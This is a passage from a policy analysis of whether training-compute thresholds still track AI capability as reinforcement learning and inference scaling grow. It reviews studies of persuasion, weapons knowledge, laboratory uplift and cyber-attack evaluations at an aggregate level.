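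Some of the disagreement over rates also comes from how estimates treat distilled models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves them out of its main estimate because its purpose is to relate capability to the compute of a single training run. MIRI includes them because developers will use existing models to train new ones whenever they can. MIRI's choice is right for a regulator worried about how fast a dangerous ability will spread, but it is less informative about the leading developers, who have no stronger model to learn from.

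### Does compute still rank models of the same date?

Pilz, Heim and Brown argued in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that greater efficiency lets more people reach a given capability and lets developers with the most compute reach new ones. Efficiency gains alone therefore do not let small developers overtake large ones. If one developer has 10^26 FLOP, another has 10^24, and a new method makes both six times as efficient, the first still has a hundred times as much effective compute. If the gains grow with scale, its lead widens. On this argument, compute could still be used to rank models from the same year.

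Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, give some evidence that the compute needed for a given capability falls. Many of their developers have relatively little compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet in the first five months of 2026, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months on the Capabilities Index. To measure the lag, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Requiring the open model's score to be strictly higher raises the lag to six months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cyber abilities.

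So the developers with more compute stayed ahead, as Pilz, Heim and Brown would expect, but not by much. Epoch AI warns that its method may understate how far open models lag, because they tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

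A longer lag would also fit the estimates of catch-up better. If open developers train with a tenth of the leaders' compute and are four months behind, the compute requirement must be falling tenfold every four months, or 1,000× a year. With a lag of eight months, the rate is 32× a year, which is within MIRI's range. The tenfold difference in training compute is only a guess based on spending, which also covers experiments and serving customers.

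Comparing individual models tests the ranking more directly. These five all came out in July or August 2025. Epoch AI describes the first two compute figures as speculative.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, open) | 4.9 × 10^24 | 141 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking (Alibaba, open) | 4.8 × 10^24 | 146 |
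| Kimi K2 (Moonshot, open) | 3.0 × 10^24 | 141 |

The two models with the most compute have the two highest scores, so scores roughly follow compute. But Grok 4 used about a hundred times as much compute as Qwen3 and scored less than two points higher, a difference well within the margin of error. GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 with about an eighth of the compute. Compute would be a reasonable guide to which of these models to test first, but a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would leave out Qwen3 and include Grok 4, which was hardly more capable. Part of the mismatch may come from reasoning training, for which xAI used an unusually large amount of compute.

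## Compute moves to reinforcement learning and to use (from late 2024)

Reasoning training became widely known in September 2024, when OpenAI released an early version of o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes a model that writes a long internal chain of thought before it responds. OpenAI reported that o1 placed among the top 500 students in the United States on AIME, a qualifying exam for the national Mathematical Olympiad, and scored higher than people with PhDs on GPQA.

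OpenAI also published two graphs of o1's accuracy on AIME. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, describes accuracy rising roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, and rising at least as much with more compute for each answer. The newsletter interprets the first graph as showing pre-training, but the philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, labels it post-training. So o1 was improving in two ways that the pre-training scaling laws did not describe. Both get expensive, because each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the compute again.

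### Learning from marked answers

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers and learns from their scores, whereas in pre-training it learns to predict existing text. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical version. The model receives 48 mathematics problems and writes 16 solutions to each, with up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning before each final solution. A program scores each solution +1 if its final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. The training step then makes the tokens in better-than-average solutions more likely and those in worse-than-average solutions less likely.

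Each problem has its own average. If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, the average score is −0.5, so each right solution counts for +1.5 and each wrong one for −0.5. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every solution counts for zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This kind of reinforcement learning therefore needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. Pre-training supplies most of that ability, and Khatri and colleagues also fine-tuned their model on examples of reasoning before starting reinforcement learning.

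The program marks only the final answer, so training doesn't specify how the model should reason. Long reasoning helps because a model predicts each token from the ones before it, so it can build on intermediate results it has written down and correct earlier mistakes. Every extra token requires another 2N operations, where N is the number of active parameters. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^13 operations to write a 100-token answer, and a hundred times as many to write 10,000 tokens.

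Another way to spend compute on an answer is to make many attempts and keep the best. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and 1,000 attempts make success almost certain. This helps only if someone can tell which attempt is right. People can run tests on a computer program, but they can't check a long-range political forecast in the same way.

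### Exchange rates between training and use

Developers could trade training compute against inference compute before o1. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023) studied five techniques for doing so, including repeated attempts, chain-of-thought prompting and the search that game-playing programs use to look ahead. The table gives the trades that Villalobos and Atkinson, who wrote the paper, expected to be possible for models like GPT-4 without loss of performance.

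| Kind of task | Reduction in training compute | Increase in compute per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need specific facts | about 10× | 10–100× |
| Step-by-step reasoning, or tasks that divide into easier parts | about 100× | 100–1,000× |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts | 1,000–10,000× | 100,000–1,000,000× |

They had seen the last kind of trade only in programming problems and formal mathematical proofs. Where answers were hard to check, repeated attempts could make up for at most a tenfold difference in training compute, and this took about 28 times the compute per answer. These estimates are rough extrapolations from a few settings, such as the board game Hex, and they predate models trained to reason.

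*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives newer figures from public test runs of many models. To score 70 percent on the hardest GPQA questions, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens for the test, while models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference makes up for one order of magnitude less training, but these token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

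Token counts are also a poor measure of inference compute here, because a model trained with less compute is usually smaller and uses fewer operations per token. If both models were trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the larger would have about 290 billion parameters and the smaller about 91 billion. The larger model would use 6.4 × 10^16 operations to take the test, and the smaller one would use 2.9 × 10^17, or 4.5 times as many. The smaller model needs 9 × 10^24 fewer operations for training but 2.3 × 10^17 more each time it takes the test, so its total compute stays lower for about 40 million runs.

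A company with a popular product could easily serve enough answers to make training the larger model the better choice, but someone who wants a few hundred difficult answers never would. An attacker is more likely than a chatbot company to want only a few hundred, so the option of using more compute per answer instead of training a larger model is more worrying for safety than its commercial use suggests.

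How far inference compute can replace training compute depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compares two models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, the second trained with nine times as much compute. Each can run at low, medium or high reasoning effort. The larger model scored higher at every token budget. It also gained about five times as much from additional tokens on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, though the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench. The larger model generally gained more than the smaller one on harder tests. Although two models are a small sample, this suggests that inference replaces training compute less effectively on harder tasks, since a small model that gains little from thinking longer cannot catch up that way. Ruiloba Portilla, however, writes that the replacement is most effective on harder tasks.

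In every half-year of data, scores also levelled off or fell when models reasoned beyond a certain number of tokens, although that number generally grew over time. This is weaker evidence of a limit than it looks, because the curves join the best runs of different models at each token budget instead of following one model as its budget grows. They also leave out repeated attempts, the technique with the widest range in 2023.

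### An S-shaped curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues asked whether developers could forecast the results of reinforcement learning as they forecast pre-training loss. They used more than 400,000 hours of time on Nvidia GB200 chips, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They kept 1,000 problems out of training and measured the share of attempts on them that succeeded, R, as compute C grew. The curve they fitted is

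R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the success rate climbs. In an invented example, a model starts at 25 percent, has a ceiling of 65 percent, and reaches the halfway point after 5,000 chip-hours, with B = 1. It scores 45 percent at 5,000 chip-hours, 52 percent at 10,000, 61 percent at 50,000 and 63 percent at 100,000. Increasing compute tenfold from there would add less than two points.

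Far above C_mid, this curve is nearly a power law. The gap to the ceiling shrinks as C^(−B), much as reducible loss shrinks in pre-training. The curve and a power law differ earlier in a run, which matters a great deal for forecasts made from early results. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the results between 1,500 and 50,000 chip-hours, and it predicted that the model would eventually solve everything. When they started the fit at 5,000 hours, the predicted ceiling fell to 74 percent. The S-shaped curve gave 64.5 percent in both cases, and the actual run levelled off near 65 percent.

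For their main test, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours and continued the run to 100,000. The later results stayed close to the prediction. A similar test on a larger mixture-of-experts model, Llama 4 Scout, extended the curve from 16,000 hours to 45,000. These tests extrapolated by factors of two and about three, whereas OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from models with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. A doubling near the ceiling is also easy to forecast, because so little changes. The stability of the predicted ceiling is better evidence for the curve than the close match at the end of the run.

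The ceiling depends on the model, dataset and training method. In one comparison, calculating the network's last layer with greater numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. Allowing longer reasoning slowed progress at first but also raised the ceiling. Llama 4 Scout overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Some methods that looked better on a small budget ended up worse on a large one. The extra compute in these experiments went to repeating the same 53,000 or so problems, so part of the ceiling may reflect a shortage of new problems.

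In pre-training, the advantage of a better method can usually be expressed as a saving in compute, but in reinforcement learning, a developer with a worse method may be unable to get the same result with any amount of compute. One can therefore infer little about a model from the total compute used for its reinforcement learning without also knowing which model the developer started from and how the training worked.

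These results are also awkward to convert into operations, the unit used in legal thresholds. In the runs on 80 chips, 64 generated solutions and 16 updated the model. By the usual estimate, generating a token takes 2N operations and training on it takes 6N, so generation accounts for about a quarter of the operations if the model trains on each token once. It occupied four-fifths of the chips because generating one token at a time uses the hardware inefficiently. A count of operations would therefore understate how much hardware such training uses.

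Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that the ceiling can be hard to see in advance. They fitted the S-shaped curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute, a form Meta had reported for its Muse Spark model, to the first 200 updates of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Over those updates, the two fits were often almost indistinguishable. When training continued to nearly twice the compute, a run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while a run that included programming problems levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted.

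Forecasts were reliable for mathematics but much less reliable for programming and planning. This was a harder and more relevant test than that of Khatri and colleagues, who had mainly forecast performance on problems like those in training. An evaluator worried about hacking or biology can't assume that a curve that fits well for mathematics will also predict performance in those areas.

Cheng and colleagues also looked at whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. On many tests, especially in mathematics, the trained model was right more often on its first attempt but solved fewer problems than the original model when each had 1,024 attempts. On a task called BoxNet, where the original rarely succeeded, training raised the success rate from 3.8 to 9.9 percent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 percent with 1,024. Cheng and colleagues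 show mathematically that a shift among strategies the model already has could produce either pattern. If reinforcement learning mostly causes such shifts, evaluators could learn a good deal about a future reasoning model by giving the pre-trained model many attempts.

### How costly are the gains?

Ord's essay gives an exchange rate similar to the 2023 one, with ten times the inference compute on a task often improving performance as much as 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute. At that rate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would need between a thousand and a million times as much compute per answer to perform like one trained with 10^27, if the rate held over that range at all. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every user, but pays for long reasoning with each answer.

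One reply is that the price is falling fast. Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of running a standard set of tests, using the cheapest model that reaches a given score, fell by a median factor of 73 a year. At that rate a thousandfold premium would disappear in about 19 months. The rate is very uncertain, however. A weighted average gave 32,000× a year with one extreme score level included and 27× without it. Much of the fall also comes from newer, more efficient models, and someone who keeps using an old model doesn't benefit from that part.

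Ord also suggested a way to avoid paying for long reasoning on every use, as Ruiloba Portilla explains. A developer could have a model reason at length, keep the good answers, and train a new model of similar size to give them more directly. The developer could then repeat the process with the new model. This resembles how AlphaGo Zero improved at Go, where the outcome of each game supplied a clear score. Falling prices make the method more practical for language models, but Ruiloba Portilla found no direct evidence that developers were running the full loop. If it works well, the limits on inference scaling are much less reassuring, because the results of long reasoning end up in the weights of a model that is cheap to use.

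Others dispute that developers turned to reasoning because pre-training had stopped working. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* fits a trend to eight Llama 3 models and extends it to GPT-4.5, which OpenAI pre-trained with about ten times as much compute as GPT-4. GPT-4.5 scored on or above that trend. This suggests that pre-training was still giving roughly the same returns as before, but developers had found a cheaper way to improve models.

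### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that each GPT model had been about a hundred times larger than the last, and that continuing this pattern with GPT-5 would have required 10^27 FLOP of pre-training. Instead, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it was better at many useful tasks, such as programming and search.

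Epoch AI attributes this to how little compute post-training had used. Most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, so a developer could triple post-training compute with little effect on the total cost. Epoch AI estimates that the new reasoning methods let developers cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model that cost $20 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train could match an earlier one that cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. The tenfold figure comes from limited data and varies between tests.

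OpenAI could in principle have given GPT-4.5 the same treatment. Epoch AI thinks the experiments would have taken too long on such a large model while competitors, especially Anthropic, were ahead in programming. It also points out that OpenAI probably used more compute on developing GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5 if experiments are included. The reversal concerns only the final training run, which is also what most compute thresholds apply to.

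If GPT-4.5 took ten times as much compute as GPT-4, Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 implies about 2 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-4.5, roughly three times the estimate for GPT-5. The mismatch is larger for Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly eight times as much as GPT-5, but scored slightly lower on the Capabilities Index. All these compute totals are uncertain.

The share of each total that went into post-training is mostly unknown. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an open reasoning model, used 3.75 percent as much compute as its pre-training. They also say that reinforcement-learning compute grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and its successor o3, and by a similar factor between Grok 3 and Grok 4, but they give no shares for these models. If pre-training stayed the same, a tenfold increase from DeepSeek-R1-Zero's level would bring reinforcement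 learning to about 27 percent of the combined total, and a second tenfold increase would bring it to nearly 80 percent.

Scaling up post-training couldn't stay inexpensive for long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that began at 1 percent of pre-training compute would match it in eight months, and tripling it after that would be a major expense. Heavy spending might also improve models very little if a ceiling like the one Khatri and colleagues found applies to larger models, which is one possible explanation for Grok 4's modest score. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released a GPT-6 model in September 2026 but hasn't published its training compute, so outsiders can't check the forecast.

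### What a threshold measures now

By these estimates, GPT-4.5 was above the 10^26 threshold in the rescinded American order and GPT-5 was below it, so a rule meant to give early warning of the most capable models would have covered only the weaker of the two. The lower European threshold covers both. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay from the first weeks of reasoning models, similarly judged that California's SB 1047 would probably not have covered o1-preview or the smaller o1-mini, though OpenAI had published no compute figure for either.

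*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that nearly every major law on advanced AI assumes that new capabilities come mainly from larger pre-training runs. Caputo wrote in January 2025, when several companies had reportedly been disappointed by their latest big models, and he thought pre-training might be reaching a limit. The later result for GPT-4.5 casts some doubt on that limit, but his argument doesn't depend on it, because a second route to greater capability weakens the link between pre-training compute and capability even if larger pre-training runs still bring gains.

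Even if reinforcement learning is added to the compute total, as some statutes may require, regulators have no established formula for converting that total into an expected level of capability. The power laws of 2020 and 2022 describe how error in predicting text falls as pre-training compute grows. Reinforcement learning has a different objective, and an operation used for it can improve capability far more or far less than one used for pre-training, depending on how much of each the developer has already done. Khatri and colleagues left a law covering both kinds of training for future work, and Cheng and colleagues cite a 2026 attempt to relate the returns on reinforcement learning to pre-training.

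Inference compute creates a separate difficulty because the same weights now have different abilities at different inference budgets. Suppose a model succeeds at some dangerous task in 1 percent of attempts. An evaluator who allows ten attempts will see no success about nine times out of ten. An attacker who makes a thousand attempts, and can tell when one has worked, will almost certainly succeed. Evaluators therefore need to report how many tokens and attempts they allowed, especially in tests involving cyber attacks. Available inference budgets are also growing. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing capacity of the chips themselves grew 2.6-fold.

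Villalobos and Atkinson suggested that evaluators give an existing model much more inference compute than ordinary users would pay for, to preview what cheaper models will do later. They thought this could simulate a hundredfold increase in training compute on some tasks. The preview works best for reasoning and for tasks whose answers are easy to check, and poorly for knowledge the model never acquired.

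Outsiders can't measure how well training compute still predicts the capability of the newest closed models, because developers don't publish compute totals. Epoch AI's list of recent work, updated in November 2026, covers chip sales, data centres, company spending and the speed of models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. It includes no new study estimating the training compute of a closed frontier model from 2026, though its database of more than 3,700 models may contain individual estimates. Company spending is a poor substitute for these estimates because it isn't broken down by model or use. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but outsiders can't tell from that figure how much went into any one model, or how Anthropic divided it between pre-training, reinforcement learning and answering users.

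## Does dangerous capability rise with compute? (from 2024)

Researchers have mostly studied the link between compute and capability using tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. Since 2024, several groups have measured abilities closer to the harms regulators worry about, such as changing people's political opinions, answering questions about weapons, and breaking into computer networks. Few of these studies compare models whose training compute is public, and the one that best isolates the effect of compute is about persuasion.

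### Persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model for nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again. The model had instructions to argue for a particular position on one of 707 issues. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final rating between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

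To separate compute from post-training, the team gave open models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. Each tenfold increase in pre-training compute raised the effect by 1.83 points (95 percent interval 1.42 to 2.25). Across all the models, including closed ones, the gain was 1.59 points (1.07 to 2.13). The paper calls its measure effective compute, but the figures are 6ND for the open models and outside estimates for the closed ones.

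Other changes had larger effects than a tenfold increase in compute. The last column of the table shows how much more compute would produce each effect if every tenfold increase added 1.59 points.

| Change | Gain in points | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.43 | about 2× |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 | about 28× |
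| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies (Llama models) | 2.32 | about 29× |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o by OpenAI | 3.50 | about 160× |

These conversions are rough. The uncertainty in the slope alone gives a range of about 44× to 1,900× for the last row. Even 44× is a large increase in compute, yet the two versions of GPT-4o supposedly had the same pre-training. The prompt in the second row required no training and made models 27 percent more persuasive than the basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

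Among models that developers had post-trained in their own ways, a tenfold increase in compute raised the shift in opinions by only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. Grok 3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, shifted opinions by 9.1 points, while the newer GPT-4o, at an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, shifted them by 11.8. This comparison covers few models with uncertain compute, so it can't rule out a real effect of scale. But compute was a poor guide to how these models ranked, and they are the ones near the legal thresholds.

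The reply-choosing method raised the persuasive effect of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat the older GPT-4o. By the estimates Hackenburg and colleagues used, GPT-4o took about 50 times as much compute to train, and only GPT-4o is above the European threshold. They conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems. But in their own system, a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on more than 56,000 conversations scored at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and picked the best. The result shows that a small model can produce persuasive replies, but not that someone without access to a large model could select them equally well.

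Among the models with identical post-training, larger ones also made more accurate claims. This pattern did not hold for frontier models. In one experiment, fact-checking showed that more than 30 percent of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for the small Llama model. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, and the models that made the most claims were less accurate on average.

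In a follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the team limited a model to human length and speed, the model's lead over debaters who had practised against it fell from 4.1 points to zero. Much of the advantage therefore came from the length and speed of the replies, which the operator can set after training.

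Both sets of experiments used paid participants. Campaigners may find it much harder to get voters to spend nine minutes arguing with a chatbot, and the 2025 paper calls this perhaps the most important limit on real-world persuasion.

### Knowledge about weapons

The most direct evidence on biology, chemistry and computer security comes from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study of which AI safety tests measure something other than general capability. One of the tests was WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. The researchers tested 26 chat models and found or estimated training compute for 21 of them. They then calculated rank correlations, which compare only the order of the models, so a correlation of 1 would mean that every model with more compute scored higher.

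| WMDP subject | Correlation with general capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Chemistry | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Computer security | 0.86 | 0.86 |

General capability here is a weighted average of scores on 12 ordinary tests. Compute predicted how the models ranked on hazardous knowledge about as well as this average did, and a developer can estimate compute before training starts. These results are good evidence for using compute as a first filter.

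The correlations are high partly because the models varied so widely in compute. They ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which took nearly 900 times as much compute. The correlation would be weaker among models with similar compute, as in the earlier example of models near a threshold. If the 0.91 for biology were an ordinary linear correlation with the logarithm of compute, and the models' compute had a standard deviation of a factor of ten, the correlation would fall to about 0.55 among models with a standard deviation of a factor of two.

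WMDP also tests knowledge that a model can learn from text. A developer who filtered that knowledge out of the training data, or removed it from the trained model, could lower the score without using less compute. The correlation reflects what chat models had learned by 2024, when few developers were doing this thoroughly.

### From test answers to laboratory work

Misusing biology takes practical skill as well as correct answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) tested whether language models provide that skill. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks modelled on virus research with either language models and the internet or the internet alone. Of the novices with language models, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without.

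Those percentages represent about four and five people. A trial this small would usually have found no significant difference even if the models had doubled the completion rate. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A later analysis of the pooled results estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

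The trial is still a useful check on the benchmarks, because the models available in mid-2025 did very well on written biology tests. If those scores had translated directly into laboratory success, the difference between the groups should have been large. But Hong and colleagues compared participants with and without access to models, not models trained with different amounts of compute. Their results therefore can't show whether a larger model would have helped more, and they are weak evidence about the considerably stronger models of late 2026.

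### Specialised biology models

Some models are trained on biological sequences instead of ordinary text. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, generates proteins. Its largest version has 98 billion parameters and took about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute and its partners, processes and generates DNA sequences. It has 40 billion parameters, and training it on 9.3 trillion DNA letters took 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula. The estimated training compute for GPT-4.5 is roughly 100 to 200 times that of either model.

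Total compute is a poor way to compare these models with chatbots. Researchers used ESM3 to design a working fluorescent protein whose sequence was only 58 percent identical to that of the closest known one, a task chatbots aren't built for. A chatbot can explain a method to a beginner, while someone using ESM3 or Evo 2 needs to know what to ask for and how to test the result in a laboratory. Specialised models might therefore add most to what experts can do, and chatbots to what novices can do. A single threshold low enough to include the specialised models would also include many ordinary chatbots. The 2023 American order avoided this problem by setting a separate threshold for biological data.

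The developers of Evo 2 left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data as a precaution. Including them would have required about the same compute, since they make up a tiny share of the available DNA. At least in biology, a regulator would learn more about danger from a description of the training data than from a more precise count of operations.

### Cyber attacks with open and closed models

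The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' ability to attack computer systems since 2023. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. AISI used 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, and gave each model five attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens. It also used longer exercises called cyber ranges, in which a model must attack a simulated network. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

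The developers have published enough to estimate training compute for DeepSeek's model and for GLM-5, an earlier version of Zhipu's GLM-5.2. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives V4-Pro 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, or 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula. *GLM-5* (2026) gives 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion tokens, or 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Whether GLM-5.2 shares that pre-training is unconfirmed.

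| Model | Estimated pre-training compute | Result on short tasks | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 6.8 × 10^24, if it shares GLM-5's pre-training | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

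AISI summarises the gap as 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. That range fits GLM-5.2 well, but V4-Pro must be further behind on the network attack, since it did worse than a model seven months older that was not the leader at the time. The result on short tasks is more robust, because the same pairs of models matched when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens for each.

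Anthropic has not published training compute for its models, so AISI's results show how many months open models lag behind, but not how much compute they need to catch up. The results do show that a model can come within months of the leaders in cyber ability with estimated pre-training compute below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The estimate for V4-Pro is only 3 percent below the threshold and excludes post-training. In post-training, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and programming, then used them to teach one combined model. If this added even the 3.75 percent that Khatri and colleagues report for reinforcement learning in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, V4-Pro would be just over the threshold.

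The gap between open and closed models may not stay narrow. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a newer open model, was still significantly below the latest closed models. Kimi K3 did outperform GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

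### The budget for each attempt

Measured cyber ability also depends heavily on how much compute a model can use during the test. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI tested the same models at different token limits and reported their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For the leading models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

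A fixed token limit cuts off the hardest tasks first, because tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens. About 8 percent of AISI's short tasks needed at least 10 million tokens to solve, and no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million. Newer models also gained more from extra tokens. The trend in time horizons over the past year was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so evaluators who kept the lower limit would have underestimated both the models' capabilities and the speed of progress.

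More tokens don't improve scores on every test. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within its usual token budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a test's time limit or cap on the number of steps can also cause a plateau, which can look like a limit on ability.

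These budgets are tiny compared with training compute. At an estimated 2N operations per token, a 100-million-token attack with V4-Pro takes about 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of what its pre-training took. AISI estimates that such a run costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker could buy about 70 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, though more runs may not get a weaker model past a step it can't do.

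A model's abilities can also change between versions that share a name. AISI first found that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version it later received completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. AISI doesn't say how much training separated the two versions. A regulator who had recorded only one compute total for Mythos Preview would have had no reason to test the newer version.

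### Harms that need little compute

Other harms need far less capable models. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) estimated the compute needed to run existing small models for several kinds of online fraud and manipulation. Consumer hardware could handle nearly all of these uses. Puri also found that the model size needed for a given benchmark score had fallen about tenfold in a year, but he cautioned that some developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks.

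Lowering the limits on compute wouldn't solve this problem. Puri measured ordinary business and research tasks, such as transcribing calls, and each used more compute than the harmful activities did. A limit strict enough to stop the harms would block the ordinary work first. His figures are for running models, not training them, but a training threshold has the same problem because students and small companies use the same small models that a fraudster could use.

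Puri assumes that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are capable enough to cause these harms, though he admits this is not fully proven. If he is right, the case for a compute threshold has to rest on rarer and larger harms that need a leading model. Governments would have to deal with common fraud by other means, such as policing or identity checks.

### Access, safeguards and defences

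Even perfect knowledge of a model's abilities would leave much of the risk unmeasured. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected yearly harm from one kind of attack as

expected harm = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. Compute mainly affects P, by way of capability. They also multiply the result by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a paid service open to the public, less than 1 if only approved users have access, and possibly more than 1 if anyone can download the weights.

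In an invented example, attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, each success does $1 million of harm, and a model raises their success rate from 1 to 3 percent. With public access, the model adds $20 million of harm a year. That becomes $2 million if the factor for approved users is 0.1, and $40 million if the factor for open weights is 2. The model and its training compute are the same in all three cases. Nobody has measured these factors well. Anterola and colleagues call their values illustrative, and they found too little evidence to propose any threshold for biology.

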